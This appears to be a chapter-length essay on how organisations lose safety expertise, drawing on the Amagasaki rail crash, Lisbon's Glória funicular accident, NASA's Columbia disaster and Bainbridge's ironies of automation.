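The Japan Times' *JR, train driver faulted in final report on crash* (2007) reported that the commission blamed JR West as well as the driver, and cited the punitive retraining. The commission's own wording was more cautious, and used a fixed scale of confidence that runs from certain through almost certain and probable to possible. The commission found it almost certain that late braking caused the derailment, and thought Takami had probably braked late because he was listening to the radio call and thinking up excuses. It found only that the company's treatment of drivers had possibly contributed to his distraction and to his request to the conductor.

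The commission had to infer Takami's thoughts from the controls he used and what other people remembered. When it published its interim findings in 2005, its chairman said that "the data recorder could not record his mental state", as Railway Gazette reported.

Takami may also have been distracted because he was trying to write down what the conductor told the controller. Investigators found a red pencil in the cab, probably his, and he seems to have taken off his right glove. JR West's rules encouraged drivers of fast trains to note down radio instructions, even while the train was moving. A driver with no fear of retraining might also have been distracted by a radio call, although he would have had less reason to care whether the conductor said eight metres or seventy.

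### Why drivers hid mistakes

The best evidence for the effect of punishment is the account of another driver, who had taken the same curve too fast before the crash. He told investigators that at the time he was working out how to explain himself, because something he had told the control centre would look like a lie. He never reported the speeding, so JR West lost the chance to learn from a near miss on the curve where Takami later crashed.

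Drivers and conductors also hid mistakes to help each other. One driver admitted asking conductors to report his overruns as shorter than they were, and said conductors had asked him to keep quiet when they closed the doors too early. Solidarity within this occupational community helped keep managers ignorant of mistakes, whereas among British drivers it helped them stand up to their controllers.

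JR West tried to prevent this by punishing concealment more heavily. In the Osaka cases, drivers who braked late and overran a platform by 50 metres or more typically spent 7.5 days in retraining. One who gave a false account, and also went home without reporting to a manager, spent 35 days. On those figures, if a successful lie meant no retraining, a driver could expect fewer days by lying as long as the chance of discovery was below 7.5/35, or about 21%.

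Because of the heavier penalty, Takami also had more to fear from the truth after he asked for a false report than when he left Itami. The commission warned that severe treatment of people who failed to report could itself contribute to accidents, and cited the earlier speeding driver as an example.

Worry about an earlier mistake seems to have distracted Takami from the curve. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, by contrast, workers shift effort towards the tasks that earn them money, and Takami had no incentive to neglect the curve. Railtrack saved money by avoiding delays, but Takami stood to gain from a faster train only in that a smaller delay might have meant less trouble for him.

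Drivers did report some hazards, so fear does not explain everything that JR West failed to learn. On certain trains, the brake handle could come to rest between two positions, and no brake worked when it did. Drivers at Takami's depot reported this at least four times in 2004, and Takami made one of those reports, but the company did not fix it. Drivers also complained repeatedly about inaccurate speedometers, which stayed in use.

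The company also overlooked information that didn't depend on staff confessing mistakes. On a neighbouring line, an automatic system was braking trains for curves about three times a day because somebody had entered the wrong speed limits. The system kept records, but JR West said it learned of the errors only after the crash. If managers ignore both the records and the complaints, ending punishment will produce more reports without making the railway much safer.

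### The missing automatic brake

The strongest argument against blaming the company's culture is that automatic braking could have prevented the crash. ATS-P, the system on that neighbouring line, slows a train that approaches a curve too fast. It had briefly braked Takami's train before another curve at 8:23 that morning, 55 minutes before the derailment. The commission was almost certain that ATS-P would have prevented the crash at Amagasaki, a much firmer judgement than the one it made about retraining.

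JR West had planned to finish installing ATS-P on the line by March 2005, but did not approve the work until September 2003. An official in Osaka then took about six months to pass the job to the office that would carry it out. The system was still not working when Takami reached the curve.

The company had some reason to give curves a low priority. The government did not require automatic speed protection on them, and since 1987 JR West had had five accidents caused by drivers passing red signals but none caused by speeding on a curve. But in 1996 it had rebuilt the Amagasaki curve, reducing the radius from 600 metres to 304, and trains could approach it at 120 km/h. The commission said this curve should have been among the first to get the protection, since a train could topple there at that speed.

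JR West's president tried to influence the commission's findings. The Japan Times' *Accident report leaked to JR West* describes how a member of the commission gave him a draft before publication and asked for the removal of a clause saying the accident could have been avoided. The final report still contains the judgement that ATS-P would have prevented the accident.

Automatic braking would have saved the passengers at Amagasaki regardless of what Takami was thinking about. But it works only where a company has installed it, and managers need to hear about near misses to know where to install it. At Takarazuka, the automatic brake worked, and Takami released it without telling anyone.

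### Accidents across all the JR companies

In his OECD report, Evans applied to Japan the method he had used for Britain. He counted collisions, derailments and train fires on the national railway from 1971 to 1986 and on its successors from 1987 to 2006. There were 60 in 1971, 20 in 1986 and 7 in 2006. Accidents per train-kilometre fell by about 6.5% a year over the whole period, halving roughly every 11 years.

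Evans then tested whether the rate changed when the government broke up the railway. He estimated that it fell by 18%, with a standard error of 10%, which is not quite enough to rule out chance. As with Britain, he did not claim an improvement, but the figures are evidence against the view that privatisation caused more accidents.

They are much weaker evidence about how JR West treated its drivers. Evans counted accidents rather than deaths, so Amagasaki is one of nine in the year from April 2005. He also combined all the JR companies. *The Solution to Safety Crisis in Railways after Privatisation* singles out JR Hokkaido, in the north, for its many accidents, but a problem like that might not show up in the national total if the other companies were safer. Evans was also looking for a change in 1987, whereas JR West was still revising the Takarazuka timetable in October 2004. A better test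 would compare JR West with a JR company that ran similarly busy lines but treated mistakes more gently.

### What JR West changed

When the line reopened in June 2005, JR West gave trains 45 more seconds between Takarazuka and Amagasaki, but it also lowered the speed limits, which lengthened the calculated running time by the same amount. The margin therefore stayed at 28 seconds, apart from slightly longer stops at two stations, until the company added five seconds in March 2006.

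Automatic protection improved much more. JR West had it on 105 curves at the time of the crash and on 1,370 by March 2007. The government made such protection compulsory in 2006. From May 2007, JR West also told drivers that, as a general rule, they should wait until the next station before using the radio.

The commission had urged JR West to encourage reporting without punishment. It recorded nine measures that the company had taken by mid-2007, but none of them ended discipline for mistakes that drivers reported. In April 2016, the company stopped disciplining staff for accidents and delays caused by unintentional errors.

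A rise in reported overruns after such a change could mean that drivers were making more mistakes or admitting more of them. JR West could find out which by checking the reports against the data recorders that the government has required on trains since 2006. If drivers had become more honest, the share of recorded overruns that they reported would rise, even if the number of overruns stayed the same.

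## The Lisbon funicular and knowledge handed to a contractor

Technicians at Carris, the city-owned company that runs Lisbon's buses, trams and funiculars, believed that the brakes on the Glória funicular could not hold its cars if the cable broke. Like the JR West drivers who reported a faulty brake handle, they knew of a danger, but Carris's board says that nobody informed it. On 3 September 2025 the cable broke, and 16 people died.

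GPIAAF, which investigates air and rail accidents in Portugal, issued a preliminary report that October and hoped to finish within a year. It has postponed its final report to early 2027, according to SOL's *Relatório final sobre acidente do ascensor da Glória só deverá ser conhecido* (2026), so its findings are still provisional.

### Two cars on one cable

The Glória funicular climbs 45 metres up a steep street. GPIAAF's *Abertura de Investigação* (2025), a note the investigators published three days after the accident, describes how it works. Two cars, each weighing about 14 tonnes empty, hang from opposite ends of a cable that runs in a slot under the street and round a large wheel at the top. As one car goes down, its weight helps pull the other up.

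The motors are in the cars, and they only have to overcome friction and any difference in the number of passengers. Without the second car as a counterweight, hauling one empty car up the 18% slope at full speed would take about 78 kilowatts, more than the 72 that all four motors can supply together.

On that slope, an empty car pulls on the cable with a force of about 2.5 tonnes, and a full one with about 3. A new cable of the type in use would break at about 68 tonnes, so an ordinary load could not have snapped a sound one. According to the preliminary report, which O Cidadão quotes, the wires had broken gradually. They gave way inside the fitting that joined the cable to the upper car, where nobody could see them without taking the fitting apart.

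Each car has a main brake, which uses compressed air to press eight shoes against the steel edges of the slot, and a handbrake that acts on the wheels. If the cable fails, a mechanism in the car should apply the main brake automatically. A separate device at the top of the hill also cuts the power, which applies the main brake too. GPIAAF found that this device worked.

The cars had moved about six metres when the cable parted. The lower car rolled back and stopped just beyond the end of its track. The brakeman in the upper car quickly applied both brakes, but the car kept gathering speed, left the rails at a bend about 170 metres down and hit a building. GPIAAF first estimated its speed at about 60 km/h and later revised this to 41–49 km/h, according to Portugal Resident's *Not fit to take passengers*. A car rolling freely would have reached about 85 km/h in that distance, so the brakes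 probably absorbed some energy, but they were too weak to stop one car without the weight of the other to balance it.

### The 600-day limit

Carris' *Relatório Preliminar do GPIAAF sobre o Acidente no Ascensor da Glória* (2025), the company's reply to the preliminary report, quotes the report's passage on the technicians' belief about the brakes. Several technicians and workers thought safety depended entirely on the cable, so they took great care over it and limited its use to 600 days, much less than they expected it to last. But the company never formally reassessed whether the funicular was safe.

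GPIAAF had recorded in its September note that Carris thought the 600-day limit included a significant margin of safety. That may be true, but no one can tell from the number alone why the technicians wanted such a margin. Knowing that the brakes will not hold is a good reason to worry about any change to the cable, but someone who knows only the number might assume that an unfamiliar cable has plenty of life left.

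In Collins's terms, this was relational knowledge, because a technician could have explained the danger in one sentence and an engineer could have checked it with a calculation or a brake test. The weakness in the brakes may be much older than the maintenance contract, since the funicular's present design dates from 1914. GPIAAF plans to examine the original design and the later changes, so it is too early to blame outsourcing for it.

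### How the maintenance workers learned

Carris began paying outside firms to maintain the funicular in 2007, according to Railway Supply, or more than 20 years ago, according to the preliminary report as Carris quotes it. The contractor at the time of the accident, MNTC, had done the work since 2019. It also maintained the Bica and Lavra funiculars and the Santa Justa lift.

Five technicians learned the work on the job, without theoretical lessons or courses (The Portugal News, 2025). Most trades teach partly in this way, but a newcomer can copy a routine perfectly without learning the reason for it. He can learn how to grease the pulleys and where to look for damage, yet never hear that the brakes depend on the cable. If he then trains the next recruit, he can pass on only the routine. The explanation is more likely to be lost when the contractor changes, because the outgoing firm has little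 reason to help its replacement. GPIAAF is still studying the technicians' training and experience, so we do not know how much of the explanation they had missed.

The technicians could not have learned much from books either. SOL reported that the Glória and Lavra funiculars are the only two of their kind in the world, and GPIAAF found so few technical documents that it had to reverse-engineer how they worked.

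Carris pointed out that MNTC was officially recognised as a lift maintenance company. That is some evidence of competence with cables and brakes, but a technician used to lifts with redundant cables might not realise how much depended on the Glória's single cable. The Santa Justa lift, for example, hangs from 12 cables, which external auditors called more than redundant, according to Diário de Notícias' *Funiculares de Lisboa. Relatórios de auditoria externa confirmam desconformidades nos cabos*.

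The contract required MNTC to work as diligently as the job demanded and to follow the "good rules" of the trade. In an incomplete contract like this, such a clause protects only an informed customer. MNTC received €5,913.30 a month for the Glória, according to ECO News' *New tender for maintenance of the Glória lift was cancelled in August*. Carris cancelled its 2025 tender for the next contract because the bids exceeded its budget. MNTC may therefore have been charging less than the work cost, although the new contract may also have required more work.

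MNTC's maintenance records were misleading. Three days after the accident, GPIAAF wrote that maintenance was up to date and that a visual inspection on the morning of the accident had found nothing wrong. By October it had evidence that the day's inspections had not taken place during the logged period. The Portugal News reported that an MNTC worker had watched the cars in service and spoken to the brakemen several times.

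A proper visual inspection that morning would probably have missed the broken wires, which were out of sight. But false entries make it harder for the client to notice when workers neglect checks that matter. According to Diário de Notícias, the external auditors found no evidence that anyone had inspected the cable or tested it magnetically after its installation in 2024. A magnetic test can reveal broken wires inside a cable, though it works less well close to an end fitting, where this one failed.

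### The wrong cable

Under the contract, Carris bought the cables and MNTC installed them under Carris's supervision. In 2022 Carris sent suppliers the specification for the Santa Justa lift's cable instead of the Glória's and did not notice the error (Lusa, *Lisbon funicular cable uncertified, did not comply with specs says report*, 2025). The cable it received was not certified for carrying passengers.

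Carris had made such an error harder to catch. Its engineers specified the cables but had not taken part in accepting deliveries since 2020, according to SOL's *O cabo avisou duas vezes e o fabricante também* (2026). Warehouse staff checked that the right quantity had arrived. People from the department that used the cables may have looked at them, but GPIAAF found no record of this and could not tell whether they would have known what to check.

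The manufacturer's certificate prohibited using this cable with a swivel, a part that lets the end of the cable rotate, but the Glória had a swivel where the cable joined each car. A wire cable's strands are wound in a spiral, and a load tends to unwind them. If the end is free to turn, the strands can loosen, which lengthens the cable and spreads the load unevenly among the wires.

When workers first installed a cable of this type, in December 2022, it stretched so much that they had to cut off 4.5 metres, about 1.6% of its length, to bring the cars into position. A source connected with the funicular's operation told SOL that the replacement cable also stretched and needed cutting in September 2024. New cables normally stretch a little as their strands settle, so someone who knew only the installation routine might have seen this as a nuisance, while an engineer who understood the effect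 of a swivel would have had a reason to stop and read the certificate.

The 2022 cable then lasted 601 days without an accident, which probably made the next one seem safe. Unlike Railtrack, whose quality manager lacked the engineering knowledge to judge his contractor's work, Carris still employed engineers, but it left them out of the check where they could have helped. Carris itself made the mistakes in buying and accepting the cable, so we can't attribute them to knowledge it had handed to MNTC.

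The preliminary report left open whether the wrong type of cable had played any part in the break, according to Reuters' *Cable that broke in Lisbon rail crash was uncertified, report shows* (2025). Another cable of the same type had lasted 601 days, while the one that broke had been in use for 337. GPIAAF was certain that other factors had contributed.

The metal fitting at the end of the cable, which workers make by hand in the street with an alloy, may have contributed to the accident. SOL has reported voids in it. If tests show that a badly made fitting weakened the cable, the accident would be much stronger evidence that maintenance workers had lost, or never acquired, a manual skill. If the cable failed because it was the wrong type, the main lesson would be about how Carris bought and accepted parts. In either case, better brakes might have saved the passengers.

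SOL also reported that investigators suspect that bumps in the road weakened the brake shoes' grip on the slot. GPIAAF has added the shape of the track and the electrical circuit to its tests.

### What Carris and MNTC said

Carris said that its board had not known about the technicians' doubts about the brakes or the maintenance failures that GPIAAF described. Neither its maintenance department nor the contract manager had ever reported a problem with MNTC, and both had expressed full confidence in the firm even after the accident. Carris dismissed the head of the department. It said that MNTC might not have properly fulfilled its contract, and that Carris had bought the cables under a previous board.

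This shows what the board knew, but it makes Carris look less like an informed customer. The people who were supposed to judge MNTC's work for Carris had full confidence in a contractor whose inspection log was unreliable.

In September 2025 MNTC said that it was cooperating with the investigation and that any conclusion would be premature, according to O Cidadão. AMAN reported that MNTC's lawyer put off responding when the preliminary report came out. MNTC's account is therefore largely missing, including what Carris told it about the cable and whether its workers ever asked about the stretching.

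Manuel Leal, who leads a transport workers' union, said on the day of the accident that Carris's workers had made "repeated complaints" about maintenance, according to Lusa (2026). In its response to the preliminary report, Carris said that GPIAAF had found no such complaints. Both could be right if workers complained to their supervisors and nobody recorded the complaints or passed them on.

Carris and GPIAAF also disagree about who should have supervised the Glória. GPIAAF found that it fell outside the remit of the national transport regulator, IMT. Carris argued that an operator has no legal authority to set its own safety rules and supervise itself, and that IMT already oversaw the Bica funicular and the Santa Justa lift. Carris held a safety certificate that covered its lifts and funiculars, but it was for road safety management, and no one could tell from it whether the brakes would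 stop a runaway car.

### When contractors keep their expertise

Researchers studying subcontracting in other hazardous industries have found that safety depends heavily on what the client continues to do. After an explosion killed 23 people at a Phillips chemical plant in Texas in 1989, the American government commissioned a study of contract workers in the petrochemical industry. Thomas Kochan and colleagues reported in *Human Resource Strategies and Contingent Workers* (1994) that these workers tended to have less experience and training than the plants' own employees.

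In *Job Safety and Contract Workers in the Petrochemical Industry* (1995), James Rebitzer, one of Kochan's co-authors, found that contract workers had more accidents. He linked the difference to the contractors' training and supervision, which were less effective than the plants' own. Many plants avoided supervising contract workers closely because they feared becoming legally responsible for them. A client can therefore have the expertise to supervise a contractor's staff and a legal reason not to use it. Rebitzer studied injuries to workers, so his findings are only indirect evidence about a cable failure on a passenger funicular.

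Milch and Laumann's *Interorganizational complexity and organizational accident risk* (2016) reviews research on work shared between organisations and groups the hazards under economic pressure, disorganisation, dilution of competence and differences between the organisations. Carris's cancelled tender, the unchecked delivery and the lack of theoretical training would fit the first three headings. But almost any accident involving a contractor would fit at least one heading, and a list of hazards cannot show how often contracted work goes well.

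Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt showed in *Why Do Firms Know More Than They Make?* (2001) that aircraft engine makers buy control systems from other companies but keep engineers who understand them. The engine makers need these engineers because a change to one component can affect the others in ways that its supplier cannot foresee. Carris likewise needed at least one person who understood how the cable, the swivel and the brakes affected one another, even if MNTC did all the work.

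Contractors can also bring knowledge that the client lacks, as the offshore managers in Le Coze and Journé's book acknowledged. A firm that does the same job for many clients may see more unusual faults in a year than one client's staff see in a decade. No firm could gain this experience with the Glória's brakes, because only the Lavra has the same design. But cable cars and funiculars all over the world use cables and end fittings, and a specialist in those might have recognised the danger of the swivel.

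GPIAAF divided its recommendations in a similar way. It told Carris to clarify the maintenance contractor's duties and check the work effectively, and to keep its funiculars closed until a body with experience of funiculars had reassessed the brakes and how the cable is attached. RTP's *GPIAAF formalizou recomendações de segurança aceites por Carris e IMT* reports that Carris has since ended its arrangement with MNTC by agreement and transferred the contract to another company. Carris says it has strengthened its own monitoring of the work and that the new company has specialised knowledge of the equipment.

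Leal has criticised the city for continuing to contract out maintenance. Bringing the technicians in-house would make it easier for them to talk to Carris's engineers, but it would not by itself teach them why a swivel matters or make anyone act on their doubts about the brakes. Carris could test any arrangement by asking the people who accept and install its cables to examine one whose certificate rules out the intended use. They would not be told about the problem. If they refused to install the cable and could explain why, that would be better evidence of their competence than a completed inspection log.

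## NASA's move from doing Shuttle work to supervising it

Like Carris, NASA kept some engineers when it handed most of the daily work on the Space Shuttle to a contractor, but many of them now reviewed the contractor's records instead of inspecting the spacecraft. On 1 February 2003, the Shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives the fullest account of what had happened to NASA's expertise by then.

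NASA had always relied heavily on companies. In 1993, about seven contractor employees worked on the Shuttle for every NASA employee. But NASA's engineers did enough research, testing and practical work to judge what the companies did. At Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where workers prepared the Shuttles for launch, a government engineering team and a contractor's team checked each other's work.

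### The 1996 contract

The Shuttle's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before the accident. In March 1995, a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of NASA's early space flights, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended that a single company run it with much less NASA oversight. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, replied that this "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, wrote to President Clinton that removing the double check was the biggest threat to crews since the loss of Challenger in 1986.

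NASA had 86 separate Shuttle contracts with 56 firms. The two largest, Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, formed a joint company called United Space Alliance. NASA gave this company the Space Flight Operations Contract without competition, and they signed it on 1 October 1996.

Earlier contracts had paid a firm's costs plus an agreed profit. Under the new one, United Space Alliance earned fees for results such as safety, on-time launches and successful landings. It had to pass a series of safety "gates" before it could earn any of these fees. It also kept 35% of any cost savings, and NASA kept the rest.

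This contract was more careful than Railtrack's first ones. The company had less to gain from cutting corners than the contractor in Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model, who keeps all the savings, and the gates were meant to stop it from trading safety for punctuality. But a gate could block a payment only if somebody had noticed a problem. The Board cited an estimate that the contract saved NASA more than $1 billion in six years. The contract's supporters had predicted savings of $500 million to $1 billion a year by the early 2000s.

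### From oversight to insight

NASA described the change in its role as a move from "oversight" to "insight". Its inspectors had previously examined the work itself at many set points. Under insight, the contractor did most of the checking, and NASA reviewed the contractor's data, carried out audits and tracked measures of the contractor's performance.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that Kennedy Space Center had cut its government inspection points by more than 80%. At Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the Shuttle's engines, boosters and fuel tank, they fell from 49,000 in 1990 to 13,700 in 2002. Contractors' own inspections at Marshall fell from 821,000 to 461,000 over the same period, so contractors did not make up for the checks NASA dropped.

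The number of people fell too, according to figures from NASA that the Board published:

| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 1996 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All NASA staff | 3,781 | 2,596 | 1,718 |
| NASA staff at Kennedy | 1,373 | 932 | 615 |
| Contractors' staff | 26,310 | 21,029 | 15,744 |

More than half of the fall in NASA's staff had happened by 1996, before the contract with United Space Alliance could have had much effect. Budget cuts would probably have reduced NASA's expertise even without the contract.

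The inspection records at Kennedy show how insight can mislead. Between October 2000 and March 2003, inspectors recorded only 20 rejections in 141,127 inspections where they could have rejected the work, about one in 7,000. Technicians and inspectors told the Board they doubted this figure. Managers had discouraged inspectors from rejecting work and told them to help the contractor fix it instead, which left no record of the fault. Parts stamped "ground test only" had flown in space, but someone who saw only the data would have thought the work almost perfect.

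The Board considered these failings unrelated to the loss of Columbia. It also found that the official list of inspections included unnecessary checks and left out critical ones, so cutting 80% of the inspections did not necessarily remove 80% of the protection.

### Learning to review

A reviewer mainly has to know what a complete record looks like, which limits apply and whether the technician used an approved method. The technician may also know that a part needed forcing into place, or that a reading was acceptable only on the third attempt. A reviewer who used to do the job can guess where such things happen and ask about them, but one who has never done it has to rely on what the technician wrote down. A hired evaluator of an AI system may likewise have to rely on the developer's test results.

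A reviewer who has only ever reviewed records can learn the forms from other reviewers, but knowing what to ask comes from working on the hardware. Suppose an office starts with 100 reviewers who have all done that work. If 7% of them leave each year and their replacements have only ever reviewed records, about 48 of the original staff remain after ten years and 23 after twenty. The office stays the same size and may still finish every review on time.

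NASA lost experienced people faster than it would have through ordinary retirement, because it paid staff to leave and froze hiring for most of the 1990s. In November 1996, the safety panel found that the changes to the Shuttle programme had not created unacceptable risks. By March 2000, a team led by Harry McDonald, the director of another NASA centre, warned that some important technical areas were "one-deep". The team wanted NASA to add its own staff rather than more contractors. The Board later concluded that job cuts and outsourcing had removed the "hands-on systems knowledge" that had once allowed NASA to oversee safety.

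Some of NASA's leaders had foreseen the problem. They began building the X-38, a prototype lifeboat for the space station, in-house, partly to give young engineers practical experience. In 2001, the White House proposed cancelling the project to control the station's costs.

### The Crater calculation

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam came off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 mph. Analysts spotted the strike on film the next day. Engineers from NASA, United Space Alliance and Boeing, which by then owned Rockwell's half of United Space Alliance, formed a Debris Assessment Team to work out whether the wing could survive the heat of re-entry. Brittle tiles protected the wing's underside, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard material, protected its front edge.

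A Boeing engineer in Houston estimated the damage to the tiles with a program called Crater. It calculates how deep a projectile will go, *p*, as

*p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V₀)^⅔ ÷ (S^¼ × T^⅙)*,

where *L*, *d* and *ρ* are the projectile's length, diameter and density, *V* is the speed at which it hits the tile head-on, and *V₀* is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating. *S* and *T* are the tile's strength and density.

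Engineers had checked Crater, the formula that predicted how deep a hole debris would make in the Shuttle's tiles, against tests with projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, fired at single tiles. Columbia's foam measured about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as much. Its diameter was 6 inches, and the formula's approved range stopped at 2. For pieces of the same shape, the predicted depth rises in proportion to the diameter, so Crater predicted a hole three times as deep as for a 2-inch piece. No one had tested whether that was right.

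Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the thickness of the tile, which could have exposed the aluminium beneath. The team discounted this prediction, partly because Crater had overestimated the damage in the earlier tests and partly because it did not include the tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. But those tests used small pieces, and they gave no reason to think that Crater would also overestimate the damage from a piece 400 times as large.

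For the wing's front edge, the team used a similar formula based on 1984 tests with ice. Ice would break through the panels if it struck at more than 15 degrees. On one of the possible paths the team considered, the foam hit the panels at 21 degrees, but the engineers judged that it would not break through because foam is less dense than ice. In July 2003, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a real panel, and it made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

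The engineer who ran Crater was formally trained but had used it only twice before, and he had doubts about using it for such a large object. Experienced Boeing engineers in Huntington Beach, California, had carried out or supervised all such analyses on earlier missions, but he did not consult them. Boeing finished moving the work to Houston in the month of the launch. The Board thought the Houston team's training had been good, but the team did not yet understand Crater as well as the senior engineers did. The Houston team did not make full use of the California engineers' experience, partly because of the contractual arrangements for the move.

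Boeing defended the move in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Brain Drain Linked to Shuttle Disaster*. The company said it had tried hard to capture what the California engineers had learned over 20 years. It acknowledged losing some key people but said the new team was stronger and closer to NASA's Shuttle office. The training seems to have taught the Houston engineer enough to have doubts, but he lacked the standing or experience to press them.

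We can't know whether the California engineers would have reached a different conclusion. The work also moved from one Boeing office to another, so the company could have lost this expertise whatever NASA's inspectors did. NASA's move away from hands-on work mattered more later, when its own managers had to judge the analysis.

### How the doubts disappeared

The Debris Assessment Team didn't know exactly where the foam had hit, so it wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. Engineers and managers made three requests, and all failed. Senior managers asked who had a "mandatory" need for pictures. Without the pictures, the engineers could not show that the wing was dangerously damaged.

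At 7 a.m. on 24 January, the team presented its results to Don McCormack, who ran the room that provided engineering support to mission managers. So many engineers came that some stood in the corridor. The presenters stressed that they did not know where the foam had struck and that Crater had never been tested on anything so large, but they still concluded that their analysis did not show a threat to the crew.

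An hour later, McCormack summarised this to the Mission Management Team without the engineers' charts. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size and where and how it had hit. But he described Crater as the engineers' official tool, and the transcript the Board published doesn't mention its tested range. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, restated the conclusion as no burn-through, though some tiles might need replacing after landing. Nobody asked a technical question. The official minutes left out the foam strike, and an engineering log recorded that there appeared to be "no safety of flight issue". The night before, a flight director had e-mailed the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

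The method's limits could get lost without anyone lying, because each summary was shorter than the one before and the limits were easier to leave out than the result. Any manager could have asked how large the test pieces were and learned what was wrong, but one who had worked with such tests was much more likely to think of asking.

Some engineers misjudged the danger as well as the managers. On 27 January, several at NASA, including the team's co-chair Rodney Rocha, agreed that there was no threat to the flight, although most of those involved still wanted pictures. Ham had also assumed that little could be done about any damage. NASA later worked out that if managers had confirmed serious damage within the first week, they might have launched the Shuttle Atlantis by 10 February, five days before Columbia's crew would have run out of the chemical that removed carbon dioxide from their air.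 The rescue would have needed almost everything to go right.

### Challenger and the acceptance of small deviations

NASA lost the Shuttle Challenger before it had this contract. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its boosters. A presidential commission found that the joint's rubber seals had not worked properly on earlier flights. NASA and the booster's maker, Morton Thiokol, had come to treat this as an acceptable risk. The commission also found that NASA had expected the contractor to prove that launching was unsafe, the same burden of proof the engineers faced in 2003.

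The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers find that a part does not behave as designed, study the problem and decide that the risk is tolerable. The next flight succeeds, so they start to regard the fault as normal and judge the next, slightly worse fault against it. Competent engineers can do this without breaking any rules.

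The foam strikes fit her account closely. In October 2002, a piece of foam from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters and dented the cover of an electronics box. Managers approved the next flight, partly because foam had never seriously endangered a Shuttle in 112 flights. When Ham reread their reasoning during Columbia's mission, she called it "lousy". The record was weak evidence because even if foam had a 1% chance of destroying a Shuttle on each flight, NASA would have had about one chance in three of completing 112 flights without such a loss.

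Experience can make this problem worse. Calvin Schomburg, a NASA tile expert, thought the foam had caused only a maintenance problem, which reassured managers. He had seen earlier strikes do no serious harm, but he was not an expert on the carbon panels. A newcomer who had never seen a Shuttle return safely with damaged tiles might have been more frightened.

Other details count against blaming the 1996 contract. The contract never covered the fuel tank that shed the foam, because Marshall had resisted handing over its contracts. United Space Alliance's staff correctly classed the strike as outside previous experience, and one of the company's managers made one of the three requests for pictures.

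The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's budgets, history and culture as well as the foam. It also thought schedule pressure might have influenced managers. They had promised to launch a section of the space station by 19 February 2004, and a serious foam problem could have delayed the flights before it. Vaughan helped write the Board's report, so its agreement with her is not independent confirmation.

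Lost expertise helps explain why an inexperienced team did the analysis and why no manager questioned the method, but normalisation and schedule pressure better explain why managers had decided that foam was harmless before they saw any analysis.

### NASA's expertise since Columbia

The Board wanted engineers independent of the Shuttle programme to control its technical requirements. It also wanted an independent safety organisation. In 2003, NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center, whose staff could investigate a programme's problems without relying on that programme for money. NASA later gave engineers outside each programme's management formal authority over technical standards. From 2005, crews inspected their Shuttle's heat protection in orbit, and NASA planned how to rescue them if they found serious damage.

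Unlike Network Rail, NASA did not bring the contracted work back in-house. The Shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, with no further deaths. Even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 flights without a loss would have been about two in three, so we can't tell from this record how much the changes helped.

NASA now often buys a service instead of a spacecraft. Safety+Health's *NASA advisory panel looks at contractor safety, Mars mission risks* explains that under these "service contracts", NASA does not oversee a contractor's development and production the way it used to. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2024* (2025) warned that the planned move to commercial space stations carries considerable risks, including some that NASA cannot fully control.

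In its next annual report, in February 2026, the panel was more worried about NASA's own staff. According to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, the panel warned that budget cuts would leave NASA with its smallest workforce since 1960, and that the agency was losing the technical oversight it needed for its Moon missions and the station's last years. Starlust's *Build, buy or outsource?* reports that the panel advised NASA to keep strong engineering knowledge in-house and suggested turning some contractors' jobs into civil service posts. NASA said its administrator, Jared Isaacman, accepted that the agency had to "raise the bar", including in how it structures oversight. The panel's warnings are the judgements of experienced advisers, and staff numbers alone can't show whether the remaining engineers are worse at reviewing contractors' work.

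In a recent case, thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule failed as it carried two astronauts to the space station in June 2024, and NASA sent it home without them. Investigators found hardware failures, gaps in the capsule's qualification for flight, and mistakes by leaders, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Boeing Starliner*. They also found that the wish to keep two commercial companies flying crews had influenced engineering decisions. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that NASA put the flight in the same class of mishap as the losses of Challenger and Columbia, and that the investigators blamed NASA's leadership and culture as well as the hardware.

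Starliner therefore partly supports the panel's concern about oversight, but the pressure to keep Boeing flying also resembles the schedule pressure of 2003. Buying flights as a service cannot be the whole explanation, because SpaceX had been carrying NASA's crews under the same programme since 2020, and one of its capsules brought the two astronauts home.

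## Pilots, signallers and accountants after automation

NASA's engineers lost practical experience when contractors took over hands-on work on the Shuttle. When a machine takes over the work, people can lose experience even while they keep their jobs. Lisanne Bainbridge explained how this happens in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is about people who run industrial plants and includes some examples from aircraft cockpits.

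### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much of their work as he can. He leaves them the tasks he cannot work out how to automate, and expects them to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

Taking over from an automatic system requires skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes it swing to either side of the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may now handle the plant like a novice. He may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from his own correction. He also needs more skill than he would on an ordinary day, because something has usually gone wrong by the time he takes over.

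An operator who takes over from automation also needs to understand the process. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they more easily recall knowledge they use often. The operator needs to know the plant's current state too. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which someone who takes over in an emergency can't do.

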